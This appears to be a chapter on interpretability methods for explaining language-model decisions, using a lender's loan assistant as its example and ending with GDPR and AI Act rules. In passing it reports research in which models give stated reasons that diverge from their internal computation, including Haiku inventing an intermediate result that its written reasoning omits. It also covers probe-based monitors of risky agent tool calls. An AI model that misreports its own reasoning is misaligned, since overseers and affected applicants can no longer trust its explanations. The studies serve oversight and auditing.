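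Some labels fail this check. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) applied it to the features whose removal most damaged a model's predictions. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the labels had an average AUROC of 0.55 with one pair of models and 0.67 when the two swapped roles. In the first arrangement, using a feature's label to predict when it would be active was hardly better than guessing.

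The method can mislabel a feature because the strongest examples may not be typical. A feature could be most active on texts about gaps in employment but also respond weakly to any interruption, such as a missed month of payments. The label "breaks in employment" would then be wrong for many of the texts that activate it.

A feature's label also depends on which labels the person or model assigning it can choose from. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) started with 46 topics in finance and economics. They had a language model write example texts about each topic, then assigned features to the topics whose texts activated them most strongly and selectively. This gave them 7,278 economic features out of 131,072 in a public dictionary for Gemma-2-9B. But Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has a broader label for the feature they chose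 to represent risk aversion, "avoidance and caution in various contexts", so a warning on a medicine bottle might activate it too.

Tatsat and Shater used features to flag biased language in loan texts. They wrote biased statements, selected the features that were consistently active on them, and measured what share of each new text's active features came from this set. A text that treated a single mother as high-risk scored 41%, and their system flagged it. A neutral text that mentioned only income and the debt-to-income ratio still scored 25%, so some of the "bias" features probably respond to loan applications in general. The published demonstration used five short texts, too few to estimate how often the system would be wrong.

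### Looking up the features behind one answer

An analyst needs a dictionary made for the exact model and layer she wants to read. As of 2026, public dictionaries include Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen Scope for Qwen models, and others for GPT-2, Pythia and GPT-OSS 20B. Neuronpedia lets users search for features by keyword and read the texts that activate them. SAEBench provides standard tests for comparing SAEs. Researchers have also trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but customers can't read those models' activations.

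If the lender ran its loan assistant on one of the open models, the tester could examine the applicant's REFER decision in five steps:

1. Run the file through the model and save the activations at every token, at the layer the dictionary covers.
2. Pass them through the encoder and list the features with values above zero.
3. Subtract each feature's average value on other loan files, to remove those that any loan file activates.
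4. Look up the labels of the remaining features and read passages that activate them weakly as well as strongly.
5. Estimate how much each feature affected the answer.

For the last step, Chen and colleagues multiply a feature's activation by a gradient, which shows how fast the answer's score changes as the feature becomes more active. Adapted to the loan decision, the contribution of feature $j$ is

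$$c_j = \sum_s z_{js}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{js}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{P(\text{REFER})}{P(\text{APPROVE})}$$

where $z_{js}$ is the feature's activation at token $s$. Suppose REFER has a probability of 0.80, so $\ell$ is 1.39, and four features are each active at one token:

| Label | Activation | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in formal documents | 14.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
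| Debts and monthly payments | 9.0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Breaks in employment | 6.0 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Steady income | 4.0 | −0.10 | −0.40 |

The most active feature made no difference to the answer, so a list sorted by activation would mislead the tester. "Breaks in employment" had the largest contribution. Without it, $\ell$ would fall to about 0.49 and the probability of REFER to about 0.62. These predictions assume that the answer's score changes linearly as the feature weakens. To test them, she would have to switch the feature off and run the model again.

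### Do features make better detectors?

An analyst can also train a probe on feature values instead of raw activations. Goodfire, which sells interpretability technology, describes in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) what its researchers believe was the first enterprise use of SAEs to screen text for a language model. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from the Japanese and English messages its AI agents receive before processing them further.

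The detector runs each message through a small observer model, Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE turns the 4,096 activations at each token into 32,768 feature values, and a classifier uses these to decide whether the token is personal data. The developers trained the detector only on artificial messages to protect customers' privacy, then tested it on real ones.

The detector's F1 score was 96%, compared with 51% for the same Llama model when prompted to find the personal data. The detector performed about as well as GPT-5 Mini at a tenth of the cost, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.1 at one five-hundredth of the cost. But the Llama comparison is between a trained detector and a prompt alone, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the SAE. A probe on raw activations would also avoid most of the cost of a large model.

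Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, for the task. DeBERTa found as many items as the SAE probe when detectors had to mark each item's exact boundaries, and more when marking half of the item was enough. Goodfire argues that probes are easier to extend, because a company that already runs the observer can add another probe at almost no extra cost. This argument is reasonable for a company with dozens of things to detect, but weaker for one with a single task.

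More surprisingly, SAE probes kept finding personal data in real messages much better than probes on raw activations did. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues had found that SAE features usually gave probes no advantage. A Google DeepMind team reported the same year that SAE probes worked less well on unfamiliar data, and announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority.

Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference. The gap between artificial and real messages may have been larger than in the earlier tests, and its detector classified single tokens instead of whole prompts. Most of the earlier dictionaries had 32 features per neuron, which may split concepts too finely for a small training set, while Goodfire's had 8. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama handles less well. On English alone the SAE probes had no advantage, so a company with mostly English text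 has little reason to expect the same benefit. Goodfire has not established which of these plausible explanations is right.

Barclays's analysts found the opposite in a test on AI agents, which are language models that work in steps and can call external tools, for example to look up a balance sheet or send an email. In a 2026 paper, Tatsat and Shater tried to predict before each step whether the agent needed a tool and how risky the next tool call would be. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before the step, converted them into features and trained a linear probe for each question. They then compared these with probes on the raw activations:

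| Prediction and model | Raw activations | SAE features | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, GPT-OSS 20B | 81.8% | 75.3% | 51.5% |
| Tool needed, Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 50.9% |
| Level of risk, GPT-OSS 20B | 94.0% | 90.3% | 88.8% |
| Level of risk, Gemma 3 27B | 96.3% | 88.5% | 86.7% |

The last column, calculated from the test data for the SAE probes, shows that 90.3% accuracy on risk is only slightly better than a monitor would achieve by always answering "low", because most tool calls were low-risk. However, the SAE probe for GPT-OSS identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, all of which such a monitor would miss. When the probes were tested on a second benchmark without retraining, those using raw activations did better in three of the four comparisons.

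Tatsat and Shater kept the SAE probes anyway, because an auditor can inspect the features behind a warning. Gemma's top features for risk had labels about passwords and logging in, which make sense for a monitor meant to catch risky account actions. The labels for tool need are harder to interpret, including "numbers and numerical data", "legal and formal language" and "high-freq common words, punctuation". An auditor could reasonably suspect that the probe had learned what prompts requiring tools tend to look like in this dataset.

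Tatsat and Shater also set the top features to zero and ran the probe again. Removing ten features changed the probe's answer on 4 of 10 steps for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed it on only 1 of 10 for Gemma. This tested only the monitor, because the agent never acted on the altered activations. It shows which features the warning depended on, but not why the agent called a tool, which they leave for later work.

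Features can also predict well in finance. Chen and colleagues used company news to predict share returns and built portfolios from the predictions. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 3.67 with the model's raw activations, 3.84 with only the 50 most predictive labelled features and 5.22 with all 7,278 features. SAE features are therefore not always worse for prediction, but a company should still try raw activations first and use features only if they do better or if somebody will inspect them.

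### Comparing features with the model's stated reasons

If a feature list shows what the model was computing, an analyst could use it to check the reasons the model gives. Chen and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2-9B. The model read *Wall Street Journal* articles and forecast whether each would raise or lower 14 economic quantities, such as employment and the S&P 500 share index.

The active features changed with the question. One article reported that the bank BNY Mellon had lost a large client for its exchange-traded funds and was cutting about 200 jobs. Features for passive investing were prominent when the model had to forecast the share index, while features for human resources were prominent when it had to forecast employment.

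The researchers then asked the model which of the 46 topics mattered for each forecast and had it give them weights that added up to 100. They averaged these weights and the sizes of the feature contributions over all the articles, then calculated the correlation between the two averages across topics. The correlation was statistically significant for ten of the fourteen forecasts, but not for the other four, which included the interest rates on Treasury bills and corporate bonds.

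Chen and colleagues call this a "stark disconnect" in their summary, which is stronger than their finding of partial agreement. The comparison can't show which account is wrong when the two disagree. The contributions depend on the topic labels and the straight-line approximation. The stated weights came from a separate prompt that asked the model to choose topics before it made its forecast, so the model may have worked differently in the two runs. Because the researchers averaged over many articles, even a high correlation wouldn't show that the model's reasons were faithful for any particular article.

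A counterfactual test would be worth running if the reasons given by the lender's assistant didn't match its features. If the assistant cited the debt-to-income ratio but the employment features contributed most, the tester would know to change both the ratio and the employment details.

### Would another dictionary contain the same features?

A lender that cites "feature 471" to an auditor assumes that the feature belongs to the model and is not an artifact of training the SAE. One way to check is to train the SAE again from a different random starting point. Paulo and Belrose did this for Llama-3-8B in 2025 and found that the two runs shared only 30% of their features, according to Delisle and Tan.

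An SAE's features also depend on how much data it was trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared small training runs with one that used 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type of SAE for Gemma-2-2B preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the 500-million-token version, but only 2% of its features closely matched features in that version. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. In another type of SAE, the nearest counterpart of a feature labelled as medical, particularly cancer, was one labelled as mathematical expressions and code. A vendor's figure for reconstruction quality therefore doesn't show whether the individual features are reliable.

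In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues reported that partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones on several common tests, including tests of how interpretable the features were. A feature with a sensible label may therefore not be a concept that the model uses.

Delisle and Tan traced part of the problem to massive activations, a few extremely large values that occur in many language models. In the middle layers they studied, these values caused 70% to 99.9% of all the variation to lie along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs everything else badly. With $w$ for the direction's share of the variation,

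$$\text{error on everything else} \approx \frac{\text{reported error}}{1 - w}$$

For GPT-2, $w$ is 0.97, so a reported error of 0.4% means an error of about 13% on the variation outside the dominant direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of all the variation but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction.

The dominant direction also distorts rankings of important features. Researchers often measure a feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much worse the model predicts text. In each training run, a different group of features combines to form the dominant direction, and their side effects cancel out. Removing one of these features leaves the others' side effects uncancelled, so the model's predictions get much worse and the feature seems important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no match in another run, compared with about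 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

To fix the problem, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. For an existing dictionary, leaving the affected features out of the ranking worked about as well. These features made up less than 4% of the active features.

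This problem affects only some public dictionaries. The error outside the dominant direction was only 2% to 5% higher than the reported error for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, but it was about twice the reported error for Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times the reported error for Qwen Scope. Excluding the most extreme 0.8% of activations, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training, almost eliminated the difference for Qwen Scope.

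The repair makes the most important features more stable, but it doesn't make whole dictionaries reproducible. Across the models, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred, with or without it. Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that groups of features tend to span the same space in different runs even when the individual features differ. If so, the information in the activations is fairly stable, but the way an SAE divides it into features is partly arbitrary. The tester would be safer reporting that several features related to employment were active than basing her explanation on one of them.

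### What a list of active features supports

If the feature labeled "breaks in employment" is active on the applicant's file, the tester can report that the model's activations resembled its activations on other texts about such breaks. She can check the label with the counterfactual files she already has. The feature should become much weaker when she removes the gap from both documents and stay about the same when she changes only the applicant's name. If it stays active without the gap, the label is wrong for this file.

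An active feature, like a successful probe, doesn't show what caused the referral. A report listing only the most active features would include "debts and monthly payments", even though its estimated contribution was small.

A feature's absence is even weaker evidence. The applicant's name may have influenced the decision even if an auditor sees no feature labelled as race or sex. The dictionary may lack such a feature, the concept may be spread over several features with other labels, or it may lie in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In Delisle and Tan's own SAEs, that part was 12% to 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. The auditor still needs counterfactual tests over many files.

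The labels alone aren't enough for someone else to check the tester's report, so she should also record the model version, the layer, the dictionary, each feature's number and activation, and some of the passages that activate each feature. Another analyst can then read the passages and decide whether "breaks in employment" is a fair description.

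## Intervening inside the model to test a cause

To test whether information detected by a probe or feature list affected the answer, the tester has to change the activations, let the model finish its computation and compare the new answer with the old one. Ablation removes an activation or component, patching replaces it with one from another run, and steering adds a direction to the activations. All three methods need white-box access.

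### Removing a part or adding a direction

In the tester's feature list, "breaks in employment" made the largest contribution to REFER. She estimated that the probability of REFER would fall from 0.80 to about 0.62 without it. To check, she subtracts the feature's pattern from the activations and runs the remaining layers:

$$x' = x - z_j d_j$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at the token, $z_j$ is the feature's value and $d_j$ is its pattern. If the probability falls to about 0.62, the estimate was accurate. If it stays near 0.80, other features may carry the same information, or the straight-line estimate was wrong.

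She can also ablate a larger component, such as one of the attention heads in each layer, which move information between tokens. Setting the head's output to zero is simple, but the head may never produce zeros in ordinary use, so the answer could change for reasons unrelated to the gap. Replacing the output with the head's average over many loan files disturbs the model less.

In steering, the analyst adds a direction $v$ with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

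$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The direction added in steering often comes from a probe's weights, or from the difference between average activations on two groups of texts. As a control, the tester should add a random direction of the same length. She should count both the wrong answers that steering corrects and the right answers it makes wrong.

### A patching experiment on the loan file

For patching, the tester needs two files whose tokens line up. She changes "14 months" to "2 months" in both the employment record and the letter. Suppose the probability of REFER is 0.82 with the long gap and 0.30 with the short one. She saves the activations from the 14-month run, then runs the 2-month file and overwrites its activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. The share of the effect that this restores is

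$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{short}}}{P_{\text{long}} - P_{\text{short}}}$$

With invented probabilities for a model of 32 layers, the results might be:

| Activations copied from the 14-month run | Probability of REFER | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0% |
| Layer 12, at the number of months | 0.74 | 85% |
| Layer 12, at the last token before the answer | 0.31 | 2% |
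| Layer 24, at the number of months | 0.34 | 8% |
| Layer 24, at the last token before the answer | 0.78 | 92% |
| Layer 12, at the applicant's address | 0.30 | 0% |

At layer 12, the relevant information is still in the activations for the number of months. By layer 24 it has reached the last token, so the tester should look for attention heads that move it between those layers. The layer 24 result explains little by itself, because the last token's activations late in the model contain a nearly finished answer, and copying them transfers that answer whatever caused it.

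The address is a control, since copying activations there should have no effect. The tester also needs to run a sham patch by copying activations from another applicant's file with a 2-month gap. If that also raised REFER, the copying itself would be disturbing the model.

She should also patch in the other direction, from the 2-month run into the 14-month run. Suppose two attention heads pass on the length of the gap and either one is enough. Copying one head's output into the 2-month run raises REFER from 0.30 to 0.79, but replacing one head's output in the 14-month run lowers it only from 0.82 to 0.79. An analyst who tried only the second experiment would conclude that neither head mattered. If the model needed both heads, the first experiment would mislead her instead. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two directions to distinguish these two cases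 from each other and from a third, in which the components' effects add up.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour persists. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) argues that this test is better than counting the components a proposed circuit shares with an earlier one, because circuits that overlap heavily can still differ in how well they reproduce the behaviour.

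### Attribution graphs and invented answers

Patching every component of a large model is slow, and the tester has to know what to look for. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for generating hypotheses about a model's mechanisms. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

Researchers trained a replacement model that imitates Haiku's perceptrons with 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment. For a given prompt, they drew a graph whose points are active features and whose arrows show how strongly one feature contributes to another or to the answer. They removed the weak arrows and grouped similar features by hand, then tested this account of how Haiku reached its answer by changing those features in Haiku itself.

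A simple case was the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph ran from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step not stated in the text, although the graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

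In another case, closer to a business decision, Haiku was given a description of a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis in the graph.

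The researchers explain hallucination by first looking at why Haiku declines to answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it couldn't find such a person. This reply came from a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. Haiku answered "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan, because features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a sport, apparently at random.

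The "known answer" features may explain how some hallucinations arise. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of these features were weakly active, presumably because his name was familiar even though the model couldn't recall a paper. Suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku refuse to answer.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of this mechanism, and the evidence for it is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The mechanism concerns questions that a model answers from memory, so a lender can't assume that it explains an invented factory closure in a summary of documents.

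The researchers gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't show why the model drew on one earlier token rather than another. For the loan file, that choice could be the most important step, since the model has to connect a policy excerpt with the employment record.

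The replacement model may also reach the same output as the original model through different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this type of replacement model on a small network whose true computation was known. The replacement could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps, and the usual penalty for using many features encouraged this. For the lender, such a graph might show the gap leading directly to REFER even though the original model first compared the gap with the policy limit. Evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

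### Reading words from the middle of a computation

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described another tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns the activations at a middle layer into a ranked list of words that they make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. The researchers first measure how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the last layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts, and store the result as a table $J_\ell$. For activations $h_\ell$, the scores are

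$$\text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

where "norm" rescales the list and $W_U$ is the table the model uses to turn last-layer activations into logits.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed words for the model's intermediate assessments, such as that some search results contained a prompt injection. The researchers can also swap the directions for two words in the activations and see whether the answer changes. The lens is therefore useful for finding considerations that the model's stated reason leaves out, provided someone then tests whether they affected the answer.

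However, the lens covers only part of the computation. The standard version finds only concepts that fit in a single token. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the representations that the lens identifies, Claude lost more complex abilities but could still speak fluently and recall simple facts. So even if "gap" didn't appear in the lens for the loan file, the gap could still have affected the decision.

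### Information that a model reads but does not use

Liu and Liu (2026) used the Jacobian lens as one of two tools to study a model's financial judgements in *Reading Is Not Using*, a preliminary draft. They inserted a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a legal settlement, into the filings of 12 US companies. They compared the model's judgement with its average judgement when neutral text of the same length replaced the paragraph. They then lengthened the surrounding text from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens without adding relevant information.

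In the shortest filings, the paragraph made the main open model 3.2 percentage points more likely to recommend selling. In the longest, the effect was 0.4 points, no more than the variation among neutral insertions. The model could still retrieve the facts for all 12 companies when asked directly. A lender therefore can't tell whether a passage affects its assistant's decisions by checking whether the assistant can quote it.

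At the risk paragraph, the model's features for concepts such as default and litigation were about 60 times as active as on neutral text in the shortest filings and 30 times in the longest. At the last token before the recommendation, neither the features nor the Jacobian lens distinguished filings with the risk paragraph from neutral ones, even in 2,000-token filings, where the paragraph clearly affected the recommendation.

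An analyst who examined only the last token would therefore have wrongly concluded that the model ignored the risk. The information may have been present at that token in a form these tools can't detect, or the model may have retrieved it from elsewhere during the final computation.

Liu and Liu tested how information from the risk paragraph reached the recommendation. Their main model uses earlier text through attention, which can access individual tokens, and through a fixed-size memory, which keeps a compressed running summary. When they processed a filing with the risk paragraph but replaced the running summary with one from the neutral filing, about 65% of the paragraph's effect disappeared. When they put the summary from the risky filing into the neutral one, 44% of the effect appeared, even though the neutral filing didn't contain the paragraph.

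Blocking all attention to the paragraph removed 44% to 48% of its effect, after subtracting the effect of blocking neutral text in the same place. Blocking only the few heads that attended to it most strongly changed nothing, so attention strength alone would not have reliably identified the heads that mattered.

The controls make these results more convincing but also show how rough they are. On average, exchanging summaries between two neutral filings moved the judgement 37% as much as the real removal did, though in no consistent direction. Another control, which blocked attention to a stretch of irrelevant text, gave unstable results, and the researchers report it as a failure. The exchange experiments also used only one neutral version.

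The study suggests a practical remedy, which is to have the model extract the relevant facts and reread them immediately before deciding. This raised the paragraph's effect in the longest filings to 8.5 points, while repeating the paragraph word for word did little. Extracting and rereading the facts also raised the effect in short filings, from 3.2 to 12.6 points, so a lender that adopts this step should check that the assistant doesn't give the restated facts too much weight.

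### Correcting an error without explaining it

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried most of these methods on one practical problem. They had the open model Qwen2.5-7B navigate live websites. At each step, they gave it a list of available actions and told it to choose only from that list. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist instead of clicking "Shop".

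Converting each layer's activations into words showed that the model produced plausible commands, such as "Search" and "Find", in its later layers. At layer 24 the word was often the Chinese for "search", which changed to English in later layers. The model seemed to have applied a sensible general strategy without checking it against the page.

A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. The researchers then turned probe weights into steering directions. The best results came from a different probe, which they applied at layer 17 once the model had begun to specify the page element. The last column shows what happened when they used the same direction after presenting the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a standard data format:

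| Strength | Invented elements corrected | Valid actions broken | Corrected with a numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | – |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% | – |

The correction rates are imprecise because they seem to come from small samples. The rates for the original format match whole numbers of cases out of 41, and those for the numbered list match whole numbers out of 31. If the first sample was 41 cases, the 85.4% is 35 of them, with a 95% interval from about 72% to 93%. It is also the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, so it is probably too high. Steering at the end of the prompt, before the model had started its answer, corrected at most 41.5%.

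The value of steering depends on how common the errors are. Of 1,000 actions, 326 would be invented. Steering would correct about 278 of these and break about 47 valid actions, leaving 95 errors. If only 5% of a lender's 1,000 summaries were wrong, steering with the same rates would correct 43 of the 50 errors but introduce 67 new ones, raising the total to about 74. The lender would have to steer only the summaries that a probe had flagged.

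The search for responsible components was much less successful. The researchers amplified or weakened attention heads and perceptrons in dozens of combinations. The best combination tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the perceptrons' output in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the errors and broke 2.4% of the valid actions.

They also added random noise to parts of the prompt and restored the original activations one place at a time. The noise had the most effect when added to the list of actions, and restoring layer 27 recovered 0.36 of the probability of "Search". But layer 27 is the model's last, so this probably restored a nearly finished answer, like the late patch in the loan example. The experiment also didn't show which property of the list led the model to choose "Search".

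Three further difficulties would also affect a company's own investigation:

- In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element before and could copy it from its history. Corrupting the list then often had no effect, just as deleting the employment record had little effect while the letter still mentioned the gap.
- Matched pairs of runs were hard to make. When the researchers removed the valid action that the model had chosen, it invented one in only 38% of cases. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28% of the time.
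- A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text gave no useful explanation. Most of the ten features that best separated errors from valid actions promoted unrelated words.

Steering worked without an explanation because it can override a mistake without identifying its cause. For example, if the tester added a large number to the logit of APPROVE, she could prevent nearly every referral but would learn nothing about why the assistant had referred anyone. The web-agent result is more informative, since the direction came from a probe for errors and steering along it left most valid actions unchanged. But the fall from 85.4% to 58.1% after a change of layout suggests that the direction also reflected how the prompt presented the actions.

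### Reducing bias in hiring decisions

Control without a full explanation can still be worth having. Karvonen and Marks, whose hiring audit found gaps of up to 12 percentage points, used it to reduce those gaps in open models. They found directions in the activations that distinguished race and gender, using a simple set of artificial examples. While the model assessed a résumé, they replaced the activations' component along each direction with a neutral value:

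$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v + c\,v$$

Here $v$ is a unit vector along the direction, and $c$ is the neutral value. If $v \cdot x$ is 3 for one applicant and −1 for another, and $c$ is 1, both values become 1. The input to later layers then no longer differs between the applicants along that direction.

The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, while the models kept most of their general performance. The correction worked in the realistic prompts where instructions not to discriminate had failed. The result is evidence that the decisions depended on information along those directions, but it doesn't show how the models turned that information into a preference. A lender that tried the same correction would still have to audit the model's outputs again, because information about race or sex could also reach the decision through other directions.

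### Objections to mechanistic explanations, and replies

Interventions can push activations outside their normal range, so that the model's response reflects the disturbance. For example, when Aghzal and colleagues amplified one perceptron's output tenfold, the model produced strings such as "VA R-1000000000". The natural errors they wanted to explain were instead well-formed requests for elements that didn't exist.

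Analysts can reduce the problem by patching in activations from real runs, using the weakest intervention that works, and comparing it with a sham intervention. Even then, the model may never produce that combination of activations on its own. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway, which gives the expected output but misrepresents how the model usually reaches it.

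A second objection is that several mechanisms can fit the same evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could check for "A or B, but not both" or for "A without B, or B without A", which produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

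The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms had matches that passed the intervention tests perfectly, 159 in total. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one.

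This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to present a circuit as the reason for a decision, because an opponent could present another circuit that passes the same tests. It matters less to someone who wants to predict or control the model. Wu and colleagues argued this in a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, saying that their explanations remained useful for those purposes. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if researchers state their goal. For those who want a unique explanation, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring the explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

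Results from small networks may not apply to large ones. In the same study, enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks, and language models learn far more. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not arise in large models, but argue that anyone who believes this needs to show why. The web-agent study's findings may not apply to larger models either, because its failures came from one model with 7 billion weights, and a larger one might have a clearer or more complicated mechanism.

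Most successful explanations come from short prompts chosen by researchers, while companies want explanations for long files and agents that work in many steps, which is a fair reason for scepticism. But even partial explanations have helped researchers predict the results of new interventions and find steps missing from the text. In one arithmetic example, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku worked backwards from an answer it had been given and invented an intermediate result to fit, which its written reasoning did not mention.

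Both positions are compatible with using interventions to confirm a specific suspicion, but it is much harder to justify using them to conclude that a model has no problems. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their methods could easily miss an important computation, so failing to find a problem is only modest evidence that there isn't one.

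## What customers, auditors and supervisors need from an explanation

The main rules on explaining credit decisions mostly require a lender to give the applicant reasons she can understand and contest, and to know how far it can rely on the system. They do not require the lender to identify a circuit inside its model. Several of these rules changed in 2025 and 2026, so older guides and sales material are often wrong about them.

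### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people extra rights when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. Under Article 22, they can usually contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Under Article 15, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

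The leading ruling on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit, neither of which fitted the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and a year's worth of other scores for comparison.

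The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining its decision. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

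The lender's tester already has an explanation of that kind, since removing the employment gap reduced referrals from 82 in 100 runs to 31. However, the Court gave this as only one acceptable form of explanation, so a vendor who claims that the GDPR requires counterfactual tests overstates the ruling. The judgment also mentions "the functioning of the mechanism involved", which in context means how the company used the person's data to reach the result, in terms she can follow. A vendor who quoted the phrase to sell activation analysis would be taking it out of context.

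The words "actually applied" matter more for a language model. They call for a faithful explanation, and the assistant's stated reason may be only plausible, so the lender should test it before passing it on.

A company can't withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. It has to give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. A lender that rents a closed model doesn't have the weights, but it has its own instructions to the model, the altered files it used in testing and the test results.

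It is less clear whether Article 22 covers the loan assistant, because REFER sends the file to a loan officer. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier ruling, SCHUFA, in which the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The score in that case came from an outside agency, but the same reasoning might apply to a lender's own assistant if loan officers nearly always follow its label. It probably would not apply if they assess each file afresh.

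### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act has two relevant provisions, both on high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud.

Article 13 applies to the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and any functions that help explain its output. A lender that builds an assistant on a rented model and runs it under its own name would probably be its provider, so it couldn't leave these duties to the company that trained the model.

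Article 86 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for deployers, notes that this right covers decisions in which a human took part. The guide says the right adds to those under the GDPR, but Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. People will therefore probably use it mainly in cases like the lender's, where an officer makes the final decision.

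The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in July 2026. Article 13 now applies to credit systems from 2 December 2027. Press accounts that give August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems are out of date.

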